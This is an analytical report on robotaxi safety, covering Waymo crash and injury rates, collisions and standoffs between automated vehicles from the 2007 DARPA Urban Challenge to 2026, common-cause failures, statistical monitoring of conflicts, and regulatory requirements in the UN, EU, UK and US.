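Waymo has published its 2026 mileage only through June, a total of 29.2 million miles. If the fleet kept up its spring pace through September, the crash rate would be about 4.2 per million miles, though some recent crashes may not have been in the database yet.

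The fall doesn't show that the vehicles became three times as safe, because the rule on minor crashes changed in the middle of 2025 and the counts may include test drives with a person at the wheel, which the driverless mileage leaves out. The rate of injury crashes is a better guide, and it changed much less. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles was 0.90 per million miles up to the end of 2025, and its later edition implies about 0.82 for the first half of 2026.

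The Los Angeles Times reports about 57 crashes per million miles for Waymo in 2023. If this rate is for Los Angeles, where Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles that year, it corresponds to about eight crashes.

### Serious crashes and who caused them

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo vehicles between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. Each crash caused an injury or set off an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

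In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light
- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after it had stopped for a passenger
- 1 when a fast car ran into a line of stopped vehicles

In another 12 crashes, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo. In two, nothing hit the Waymo. The remaining four had mixed or unclear causes.

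Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's mistakes were nearly always overly cautious ones, such as stopping in a bad place. In a couple of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. The review relies on Waymo's own crash reports, so it reflects any bias in how the company describes events.

Many of these crashes might not have happened if the vehicle behind had been automated. Teoh and colleagues found two two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo hit the vehicle ahead, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers, with an interval from 63 to 98 per cent. If every following vehicle had crashed at that lower rate, about 4 of the 48 rear-end crashes would have remained, and the total would have fallen from 78 to about 34. With a 63 per cent reduction, 18 would have remained and the total would have been 48.

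The case for a reduction is strongest for the 24 crashes at stop signs and traffic lights. The following vehicle only had to detect a stationary car where cars normally stop, and an automated vehicle can do this without getting tired or distracted.

It is less clear what would happen in the 13 crashes with a moving Waymo. The estimate assumes that a system that follows human drivers safely will also follow another automated vehicle safely, and that other makers' systems are as good as Waymo's. The adaptive cruise control tests raise some doubt because those cars reacted late and then braked sharply. If the leading vehicle brakes for a false obstacle, a follower's different sensors may give no advance warning of the braking. But a system with a short response time and an adequate gap could still stop.

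Replacing human drivers could also prevent some of the other crashes. In three of them, a driver turned left across the Waymo's path, and in four a vehicle crossed into its lane from the opposite direction. But a list of crashes with human drivers can't show which new crashes would replace them, such as one where two systems each predict that the other will yield at a merge.

### Collisions between two automated vehicles

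Federal reports confirm that automated vehicles have hit each other, but they can't be used to count these crashes reliably. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise vehicles in April and May 2023. *NHTSA SGO crash report*, on Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes the federal data, describes two Waymo vehicles colliding on a street with both systems engaged. This may be the San Francisco crash that Landymore describes in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*. Another report on the same site describes a collision between two Waymos in a Phoenix parking lot in July 2025.

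These sources therefore establish at least four collisions, all between vehicles of the same maker. Teoh and colleagues mention none between vehicles of different makers, but they weren't trying to count such collisions, so the omission is weak evidence that none occurred.

The main obstacle to finding collisions between automated vehicles is how the form describes the other vehicle. In the street collision, the field for the crash partner contains only "SUV", although the partner was another Waymo. The Los Angeles data have the same problem, since 149 of the 186 crashes in 2026 involved a passenger vehicle, a category that includes both robotaxis and family cars. Anyone looking for these collisions has to read the written descriptions, which makers can redact in part or in full.

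Duplicate reports make the search harder. Companies often file several reports about one crash, and a collision between two companies' vehicles could produce a separate series from each. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal identifier links reports about the same crash only if they come from the same company. A researcher would have to match the two companies' reports by time and place, but the published federal data omit the exact location. Waymo adds dates and locations to its own download file, but this would help only with Waymo's reports.

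Collisions between automated vehicles also complicate the usual statistics. If two moving Waymos collide, the collision adds two crashed vehicles to the numerator of the fleet's crash rate. If a Waymo hits a Zoox, each fleet records one crashed vehicle, and adding the two fleets' counts would count the crash twice.

Injury rates could miss some collisions between robotaxis because both vehicles may be empty. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, 31 had nobody inside. No injury was reported in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo vehicle was occupied. If collisions between empty robotaxis became common, airbag deployments or repair costs would reveal them better than injuries.

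Even a complete count of collisions between robotaxis would not give a collision rate, because makers do not publish how often their vehicles encounter each other. Ten collisions would be a rate of 1 in 100,000 if there were a million encounters, but 1 in 100 million if there were a billion. Waymo's share of traffic in the San Francisco region suggests that about one in 180 of its vehicles' encounters there would be with another Waymo if traffic mixed at random. The true share is probably higher, since robotaxis gather in the same districts. But the total number of encounters is still unknown, as is the number that are merges rather than two cars passing in separate lanes.

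Waymo could count encounters between its own vehicles from its location records. To count encounters with its competitors' vehicles, it would have to recognise them in its sensor recordings or exchange location data with those companies.

### Stability across years, cities and software versions

In a statement quoted by CleanTechnica, Waymo describes its safety performance as consistent despite rapid growth. The published totals are a weak test of this claim because each edition includes all the miles from the previous one. If the injury rate had risen by 50 per cent in the first six months of 2026, the cumulative rate in the four cities with earlier data would have risen by only about 18 per cent.

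A better test separates the new miles from the old. Multiplying each city's rate by its mileage gives its number of injury crashes. Subtracting the December total from the June total then gives the number for the first half of 2026. The result is approximate because Waymo may have revised some older cases. Rates in the table are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | 95% interval for 2026 |
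|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.26–0.89 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.26–0.81 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53–1.22 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11–0.99 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.44–0.77 |

The injury crash rate fell in every city, but each fall was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four cities combined, the rate fell by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 40 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise. Quieter roads may explain part of the fall in San Francisco. The data rule out a large increase, since a doubling of the overall rate would have produced about 131 injury crashes instead of 54.

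The years before that are also compatible with a stable rate. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure comes from only 16 crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues gives a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. The rise from 0.41 to the current 0.67 doesn't show that Waymo got worse, because the 0.41 is based on only three crashes. Waymo also widened its definition in October 2024 to include injuries of unknown severity. One of its files mistakenly kept the old definition and so left out eight injury crashes.

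Waymo's injury rate varies less across cities than the human benchmark does. Its current rates range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five areas, its observed rates would differ at least this much by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, but this was based on only two crashes, and Austin now has Waymo's lowest injury rate.

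Waymo's own crash rate may be a better starting point for a new city than its percentage advantage, which ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. But all five areas have little snow, and Waymo chose where to expand, so their similar crash rates don't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

Nobody outside Waymo can run this test by software version, because the company's public files divide its miles by location rather than by version. The federal form does record the version, for example "5th Generation ADS, Version 11" in a 2026 report on Platform Aeronaut. The stable overall rate makes it unlikely that updates have made the fleet much more dangerous on average, but a bad version that ran briefly or on a few vehicles could have had too little effect on that rate to be noticed.

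A fleet's total crash rate can hide a higher risk in encounters with other automated vehicles while those encounters are rare. Suppose their share of all encounters rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and each was ten times as likely to end in a crash as an encounter with a human driver. Waymo's total crash rate would rise by about 4 per cent, far too little to detect among 54 injury crashes.

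## Reported incidents between automated vehicles

Detailed reports of single incidents can sometimes show how two automated vehicles come into conflict, which crash totals can't. It helps to separate interaction failures from common failures. An interaction failure results from how the vehicles respond to each other, and probably wouldn't have happened if one of them had met a different vehicle. In a common failure, many vehicles fail in the same way because they share a fault or a situation, and each would have failed even with no other automated vehicle nearby. Both can leave a street full of stopped robotaxis, but a common failure provides little evidence about how different systems will behave when they meet.

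### Talos and Skynet in 2007

The most thoroughly documented interaction failure happened on 3 November 2007 at the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in Victorville, California. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the race on the streets of a closed air base. Eleven robots from different teams each had to drive 60 miles under California traffic law, alongside one another and human-driven cars. A DARPA driver followed each robot in a chase vehicle and could pause or disable it by radio.

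About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell University's Skynet collided at walking pace. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) uses the logs of both vehicles to reconstruct what each had perceived and planned.

Skynet reached the junction first and had to turn onto a one-way road. It pulled out about two car lengths, stopped, reversed, moved forward a little and stopped again. Meanwhile, Talos passed Skynet's chase vehicle on the left and drove up to the stop line. It detected nothing approaching from the left, so it pulled out to go around Skynet. Skynet started to move when Talos was alongside. Talos then turned right, close in front of Skynet, and they collided.

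Skynet had stopped and reversed because its planner classified the lane as blocked. The software estimated the lane's shape by joining GPS points with straight lines, which left out part of the real road on this sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Because the planner did not allow paths outside the lane, small errors in the laser measurements were enough to make the turn appear impossible. Skynet also detected an obstacle that didn't exist. This false detection disappeared after about two seconds, but the limits it had placed on Skynet's path lasted long enough for the planner to classify the lane as blocked and start a recovery routine. The routine first reversed the vehicle, then ignored small obstacles and finally ignored the lane boundaries. It allowed only one reversal, to avoid an endless loop, so when the path still appeared blocked, Skynet stood still and started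 a timer.

As Talos came past, Skynet's sensor readings happened to change slightly and the path looked clear again, so Skynet set off. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the supposed lane and not yet in front. The laser sensors on Skynet's sides couldn't measure speed. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact and lost it half a second later because it was too close. Skynet assumed that Talos would continue at the same speed and heading.

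Talos should have been waiting behind the chase vehicle, but a software bug had made its lane appear 3 metres too wide on the left. Talos also had no category for vehicles. It classified objects as moving if they exceeded 3 metres per second and as static obstacles otherwise. Skynet was travelling at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as a static obstacle inside a junction, where the designers had expected objects such as signposts and traffic islands. It predicted no movement and kept no space free in front of Skynet. About half a second before the impact, Talos found its path blocked. Its emergency plan was to brake while keeping the steering from its last workable path, which steered it towards Skynet and into the collision.

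Talos would have got past Skynet if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second. Talos could therefore have done well in both a test with a parked car and a test with normal moving traffic.

The bug was a simple mistake, but most of the other causes came from deliberate compromises. Both teams had to group noisy laser measurements into objects. Cornell's method sometimes created obstacles that weren't there. MIT set the speed threshold high because a wall seen through a gap can look like a moving car, so Talos missed slow vehicles. An earlier version of Talos had tried to recognise vehicles, but it once briefly lost track of one at a junction, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and went ahead out of turn. MIT then stopped classifying objects as vehicles, so Talos could no longer tell a waiting car from other stationary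 objects.

The qualifying rounds had also influenced both designs. In one test, the robots had to merge quickly to avoid heavy oncoming traffic, so both teams tuned their vehicles to do that. The junction where they collided had no oncoming traffic, but both vehicles still tried to enter the same lane quickly. Another test had parked cars along the road, and a parked car looked much like the waiting Skynet. This is a small-scale example of distribution shift, because behaviour that suited the tests was wrong for a junction with another robot in it.

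Fletcher and colleagues blame the collision on conflicting assumptions in the two designs. But neither robot was safe enough for the collision to be an example of two good systems failing together. Talos would also have classified a car as static if a human driver had been creeping out at 1.5 metres per second. The other robot's behaviour still mattered, because few people would reverse out of a clear junction and then drive into a car beside them. Current systems can recognise vehicles, so these particular faults are mostly out of date.

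### Other encounters in the same race

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race.

| Time into race | Vehicles | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet used the oncoming lane to pass a queue and met two robots | DARPA paused Skynet and XAV-250, then Skynet again |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into the lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider | DARPA paused Ben |
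| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos began an emergency stop and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline drove slowly towards Talos | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Odin stopped at a junction, then both set off | Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Talos passed Skynet as it moved off | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped at a junction, then both set off | Ben stopped again and Talos drove clear |

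The collision with Caroline had much the same cause as the one with Skynet. Talos took the slow-moving Caroline for a static obstacle and kept adjusting its path to squeeze past until the two vehicles touched. Talos made the same mistake with a different robot an hour and a half later.

The encounters with Odin and Ben had a related cause. Talos decided whether it could cross a junction by estimating the time to contact, which is the other vehicle's distance d divided by its approach speed v:

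$$t=\frac{d}{v}$$

When the other vehicle stops, its speed v is zero and its calculated time to arrival becomes infinite, so the junction seems safe to cross even though the vehicle can start again. If it is 10 metres away and accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives after about 3.2 seconds. Talos treated a stopped robot as having given up its turn, although Odin and Ben had only paused.

DARPA's drivers were more careful around stationary robots. When Skynet was paused in the oncoming lane, one chase driver mounted the kerb to stay well clear of it, even though a robot had just passed without doing so. Drivers in the other traffic were unnerved that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, and watched the front wheels for signs of movement.

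Fletcher and colleagues suggest that vehicles could send each other their planned movements, but acknowledge that not every vehicle would have the equipment and that some messages would be inaccurate. Better vehicle detection would help less than one might expect, because even a perfect detector would have shown only what Skynet was doing at that moment, and Skynet kept stopping and starting. The detector that the researchers ran on Talos's recordings found Skynet in only some of the frames.

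Talos took part in five of the seven incidents. This may be partly because the researchers compiled the list from the race webcast and vehicle logs, and MIT had complete logs for Talos. A close call between two other robots could have been missed if it happened off camera. DARPA intervened in three of the five close calls, so the number of collisions understates how often the robots failed to resolve a conflict themselves.

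### Incidents between different makers

The first widely reported close call on a public road is disputed. In June 2015, Reuters reported that a Google test car in California had cut off a test car from the supplier Delphi, forcing it to abandon a lane change. The source was a Delphi manager who had been riding in the Delphi car. Snyder (2015), in *Google's self-driving Lexus cuts off self-driving Audi*, reported that a Delphi spokesperson denied there was a near miss and said that the manager had only been giving an example of what the car can encounter and that Reuters had misrepresented him.

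The statement is consistent with the two cars having met. Even in Reuters' version, Delphi's car responded correctly by abandoning the lane change. The incident is therefore evidence, from a single case, that one maker's car can respond correctly to another's. The Tesla publicity video of a robotaxi braking for an Avride vehicle is the same kind of evidence, although Tesla chose what to show.

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a sidewalk delivery robot from Serve Robotics in West Hollywood. A federal crash report that Platform Aeronaut republishes appears to describe this collision, although it doesn't name Serve. According to Waymo's account in that report, the robot was crossing against a red pedestrian signal and stopped partway. The Waymo began turning right into the street, the robot started moving again, and the car hit it at 4 miles per hour.

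TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. The robot had reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its position, and was heading for the ramp when the car hit it. According to TechCrunch, the video doesn't clearly show whether the signal was red. Waymo's federal report says that the car and the robot were both damaged, but a summary of the TechCrunch article says that neither was.

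According to the same summary, Waymo's system classified the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard before the impact. This resembles the 2007 collisions, because a system that predicts an object will stay still may be less prepared for it to start moving again. But the summary doesn't include the movement Waymo's system predicted, so this is only a possible explanation. A person was also supervising the robot remotely, as is standard when Serve's robots cross a junction, and may have made some of the robot's decisions.

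The third case involved no reported contact. In early November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab in Austin came nose to nose with a Waymo. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relies on posts and photographs by the Cybercab's passenger, Chase Dowling. Dowling wrote that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane, and that a second Waymo had come up behind the Cybercab. Alvarez includes no statement from either company and doesn't say how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

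If Dowling is right, the first mistake was made by the first Waymo alone, and it could have turned into the wrong lane in front of a human driver too. The interaction failure came next, when none of the three vehicles immediately cleared the way. The Cybercab couldn't reverse because the second Waymo was blocking it. A human driver in the Cybercab's place might have waved the first Waymo back or pulled onto the kerb, but people also get stuck in narrow streets, and one photograph can't show whether the vehicles got clear a few seconds later.

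### Incidents within one fleet

On 30 July 2025, two empty Waymos collided in a parking lot at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport. Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2025) and Juurikas's *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* (2025) both give that date. This is probably the same crash as the July 2025 parking-lot collision in the federal data. The day and exact place are blacked out in the copy of the data on Platform Aeronaut, but the points of contact match, with the front left of one car touching the right side of the other.

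According to the federal report, the first Waymo reversed out of its parking space and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. The second Waymo, in the space to its left, then began to reverse. The first car moved forward at about 5 miles per hour and hit the second car while the second was still reversing. Both cars were driving themselves, and both had to be towed.

The report doesn't explain why the first car moved. It might not have detected that the other car was moving, or it might have predicted that the other car would stop. The second car had started to reverse beside a car that was about to turn towards it. In each case, the vehicles' shared software did not prevent the conflict, although copies of one system could in principle coordinate which car goes first.

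Two more Waymos collided on a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an email to The Epoch Times in which Waymo said that two empty vehicles had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn on the congested street. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a third Waymo coming the other way appeared to stop when it sensed them, and that the three cars blocked residents from leaving. Waymo's roadside staff eventually drove the two cars that had collided back to the depot.

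The third Waymo was caught in the blockage but did not cause the collision. Stopping was the safe choice for each car, and it makes sense for a driverless car to wait for staff after a minor scrape. But three cars all waiting can block a narrow street, whereas human drivers would probably have backed up to let each other out.

Waymos also obstruct each other without colliding. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that several blocked a street in both directions three days later, when one had trouble entering a garage. Juurikas mentions standoffs in Waymo's depots and parking lots, which usually end when a remote operator takes over. Robotaxis meet their own fleet far more often in depots than on most streets, so depots could provide a lot of evidence about encounters between copies. Low speeds and tight spaces make that evidence less useful for predicting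 what happens at a merge.

### Common failures

In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. Both Waymos had the same fault and met the same unusual vehicle, and they had no conflict with each other, so the second crash provides almost no evidence about how automated vehicles interact.

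A much larger common failure followed a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected up to 130,000 customers and left major junctions without traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions, and Waymo suspended service from Saturday evening until Sunday afternoon. Tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars, and Waymos reportedly blocked emergency vehicles.

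The robotaxis treated the dark signals as four-way stops, according to TechSpot. That is the normal rule, and it lets vehicles cross in turn, so it doesn't explain why the robotaxis remained stopped. Axios raises the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote support staff. If a thousand cars depend on the same staff or phone network, one disruption can leave many of them waiting at once. Some cars may also have been waiting for each other at the junctions, which would add an interaction failure to the common-cause failure, but these accounts don't establish that.

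Many robotaxis also stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026. As in San Francisco, the vehicles failed in the same way, and a conflict between them was not the cause.

Failures with a shared cause matter for safety statistics, even though they reveal little about how vehicles interact. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any day. If the failures are independent, about one vehicle gets stuck each day. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 get stuck together on one day in 1,000. The average is the same, but in the second case a whole year has a 69 per cent chance of passing without a failure. A year without failures would then be weak evidence of safety, however many miles the fleet had driven.

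Having vehicles from several makers on the road may reduce this danger but create new kinds of encounter. A software fault would stop only one maker's vehicles, and the others could keep going if the stopped vehicles left room. But a power cut or a phone-network failure could affect every fleet.

Some crashes involve two automated vehicles but belong to neither group. On 16 November 2026, a speeding vehicle in Phoenix hit two stationary Waymos. A search for crashes involving two automated vehicles would find this one, but it is not evidence about interaction because the Waymos' responses to each other played no part. Waymo's release notes mention an earlier federal report that also involves two Waymos, one of them parked in a valid space. The notes don't say whether the two cars hit each other, so classifying the incident as an interaction failure would require reading the full description.

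### Publicity and the limits of case reports

A single well-documented incident can prove that a mechanism exists, even if it never happens again. The Urban Challenge incident showed that it is not always safe for one robot to pass another that has paused. Developers can turn such a case into a test, for example with a vehicle that stops, reverses and then creeps forward.

The same case can't show how often the mechanism occurs. As with collisions, calculating a rate would require the number of encounters, which makers don't publish.

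Publicity also distorts the sample. Both cars in the Phoenix collision needed towing, but Juurikas noted at the time that almost no news outlets had covered it. A video of the San Francisco scene had more than 3 million views, according to KTVU, although staff could drive the cars away. Those cars had blocked a residential street, where people had time to film them and a reason to complain. William Riggs told the station that incidents with self-driving cars attract attention because they are new, so the attention may fade as robotaxis become ordinary, even if incidents remain as frequent.

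Suppose people film and post 1 in 10 standoffs on streets but only 1 in 1,000 in depots. Ten videos from each setting would then represent 100 standoffs on streets and 10,000 in depots. A rise in the number of videos could mean more standoffs, more robotaxis or more people filming.

Official data correct only part of this bias. Makers have to report many crashes, but a standoff without contact doesn't count as one. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driving in 2024, it knew of 22 incidents, of which 17 were crashes. It learned of the other five, which involved possible traffic violations, from public sources. Without Dowling's posts, the standoff in Austin might have remained unknown outside the two companies.

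Where the speed is known, the contacts between automated vehicles described here happened at about 5 miles per hour or less. Selective reporting probably doesn't explain this, because a fast crash between two robotaxis would attract even more attention than a blocked street. The low speeds are therefore mildly reassuring about encounters within Waymo's fleet, which are already common. They are weaker evidence about fast merges between different makers' vehicles, because far fewer of those have happened.

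## Monitoring, regulation and tests between makers

After a standoff such as the one in Austin, each maker has recordings from its own vehicle and usually doesn't have to share them. If it counts such events systematically, it can check whether its old safety evidence still holds. Regulators and rivals learn the result only if a rule or an agreement requires companies to share it.

### Keeping a safety case current

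Under UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, the maker monitors the claims in its safety case by attaching safety performance indicators to them. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing it is a sign that the claim may be false, even if there hasn't been a crash.

For example, a maker may claim that vehicles on the main road nearly always make room for its vehicle at merges. The maker can monitor this by tracking the share of merges in which its vehicle has to stop at the end of the lane. If that share doubles, the maker has to find the cause, and then change the vehicle or revise the claim.

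ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The merge of A and B is one of these, because all the sensors and computers work but the two plans conflict. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Testing before release can't find every hazard, so the maker keeps looking in the field and repeats its risk analysis when it finds a new one.

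Makers need this wider search because an indicator detects changes only in what somebody decided to count. An indicator for hard braking would miss two vehicles that stop gently and then wait for each other. The maker might notice such cases in its records of calls to remote staff and could then add an indicator for long waits.

Neither standard sets an acceptable crash rate. A maker could also miss a problem with a single rival's vehicles if it pools all its encounters in one indicator, just as it could with a pooled crash rate.

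### A monitoring example

Suppose a maker records a conflict whenever one of two vehicles has to brake hard to avoid the other. Conflicts normally occur in 1 of 10,000 encounters, so 50,000 encounters with another maker's vehicles should produce 5. If conflicts are independent, their number X follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 12 or more is

$$P(X\ge 12)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{5^k e^{-5}}{k!}\approx 0.005$$

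If 5 conflicts are expected, a count of 12 or more would occur by chance about 0.5 per cent of the time, so 12 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If the true conflict rate has tripled, the expected count is 15, and the alarm has an 82 per cent chance of going off.

The same change would take much longer to detect from crash counts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conflicts ends in a crash, so that the normal crash rate is 1 in 10 million encounters. Even after that rate triples, there is a 98.5 per cent chance of no crash in 50,000 encounters. A fleet with 1,000 of these encounters a day would reach 50,000 in 50 days, but it would need 137 years to reach 50 million, the number in which five crashes would be expected at the normal rate.

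Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the conflict rate only doubles, the alarm has a 30 per cent chance of going off. With 200,000 encounters, a threshold of 33 conflicts would give about the same false-alarm rate and detect a doubling 88 per cent of the time.

Five systems on the road make 15 pairings, and checking each pairing weekly, with 50,000 new encounters per check, would produce about four false alarms a year. Conflicts may also come in clusters, for instance when roadworks cause several in one morning. If they always came in pairs, the chance of 12 or more in the example would be 4.2 per cent instead of 0.5. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing the recordings, but only sometimes justifies stopping the fleet.

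### When near misses predict crashes

An early warning about conflicts is useful only if conflicts predict crashes. The crash rate per encounter is the conflict rate multiplied by the chance that a conflict ends in a crash, and both can change when the other vehicle is of a different kind. The first row of the table is the normal case from the example, and the other two are hypothetical pairings of automated vehicles.

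| Pairing | Conflicts per 10,000 encounters | Conflicts that end in a crash | Crash rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two systems that brake early | 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| Two systems that rarely brake | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 million |

The second pairing would set off the alarm even though it is safer than normal. The third is ten times as dangerous but would look like an improvement, perhaps because each system predicts that the other will give way and brakes too late when the other doesn't.

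Some evidence suggests that simple measurements can identify dangerous moments among human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an October 2026 European Commission presentation on tests of such measurements using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier, by that measurement, than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

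A score of 0.883 is good but too low to pick out individual crashes. A threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes might also flag about 20 per cent of normal driving. If there is one crash for every 100,000 stretches of normal driving, that makes 25,000 false flags for each crash caught. The indicator is more useful for comparing fleets or following one fleet over time. The relationship between gaps and crashes comes from data on human drivers, so a maker would have to check it again for automated partners.

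### What the rules require

Robotaxis from several makers share roads in the United States and China, while the United Nations and the European Union have written detailed approval rules. The table gives short answers to three questions about each set of rules.

| Rules | Must the maker show safety among other automated vehicles? | Must it renew its evidence? | Who receives data? |
|---|---|---|---|
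| UN regulations | Through the general safety case | Yes, through monitoring, but the treatment of updates is still under discussion | Authorities |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Through the general safety case; valet-parking rules mention them | It needs processes for software updates and new traffic scenarios | Approval authorities |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Through the general safety standard | The company must keep meeting the standard | Government |
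| US federal rules | No | There is no approval to renew | NHTSA, for crashes |
| California | Through the general permit conditions | It needs an amended permit for a wider operational design domain | State agencies |

The United Nations forum that passed the new rules in June 2026 produced two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, and can decline if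 it gives a reason.

In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This helps in one way when several makers' systems share the road, because a maker can't support a general claim about its operational design domain by passing a fixed list of tests with human-like traffic. But this approach produces evidence about other automated vehicles only if the maker or the authority raises the subject.

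The regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal for draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), clarifies that an ADS may still use an on-ramp where other road users have to adapt their speed. Human drivers merge this way, but under this guidance B could meet the requirement while relying on A to slow down, and A could meet it while holding its speed.

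UN News (2026) reports that makers must monitor and report their vehicles' performance continuously after deployment. The details are unfinished. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, makers would analyse every occurrence, though the analysis won't always lead to a corrective action. A separate list in GlobalAutoRegs includes system updates and thresholds among the topics for later work. The Netherlands has suggested controlling AI through a company's management processes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. That would save a lot of work, but an authority would depend on the maker to notice that an update had changed how its vehicles merge.

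The second phase of drafting may take until January 2029, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the first took roughly ten years. Fleets and software change much faster. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not as final validation of the technology.

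The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It also requires makers to have processes for keeping the automated driving system (ADS) safe over its lifetime, partly because of "new traffic scenarios", which could reasonably include the arrival of another maker's fleet. However, the conditions an ADS must recognise as limits of its operational design domain include rain, light, lane markings and road type, but not the kinds of vehicle around it.

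The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. Its definition of a moving object expressly includes another fully automated vehicle. The required tests include one in which a second vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the tested car, and one in which a second vehicle drives past as the tested car is about to leave its space. Neither test requires the second vehicle to be automated, but an authority can request extra scenarios from within the operational design domain, so it could ask for one with another maker's automated car.

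The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for keeping it to that standard. This responsibility should cover changes in traffic as well as in software. The government must also monitor the performance of authorised vehicles generally, so it could look at several makers' vehicles together. It planned to have the full regulatory system in place in the second half of 2027.

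US federal law doesn't require approval before an ADS goes on the road, provided the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards. The main source of data is NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which NHTSA says is meant partly to find safety defects. In a notice, the agency has asked to continue the reporting for another three years with reduced requirements. It is also updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters, which include safety cases and continuous monitoring, are open for comment until July 2027.

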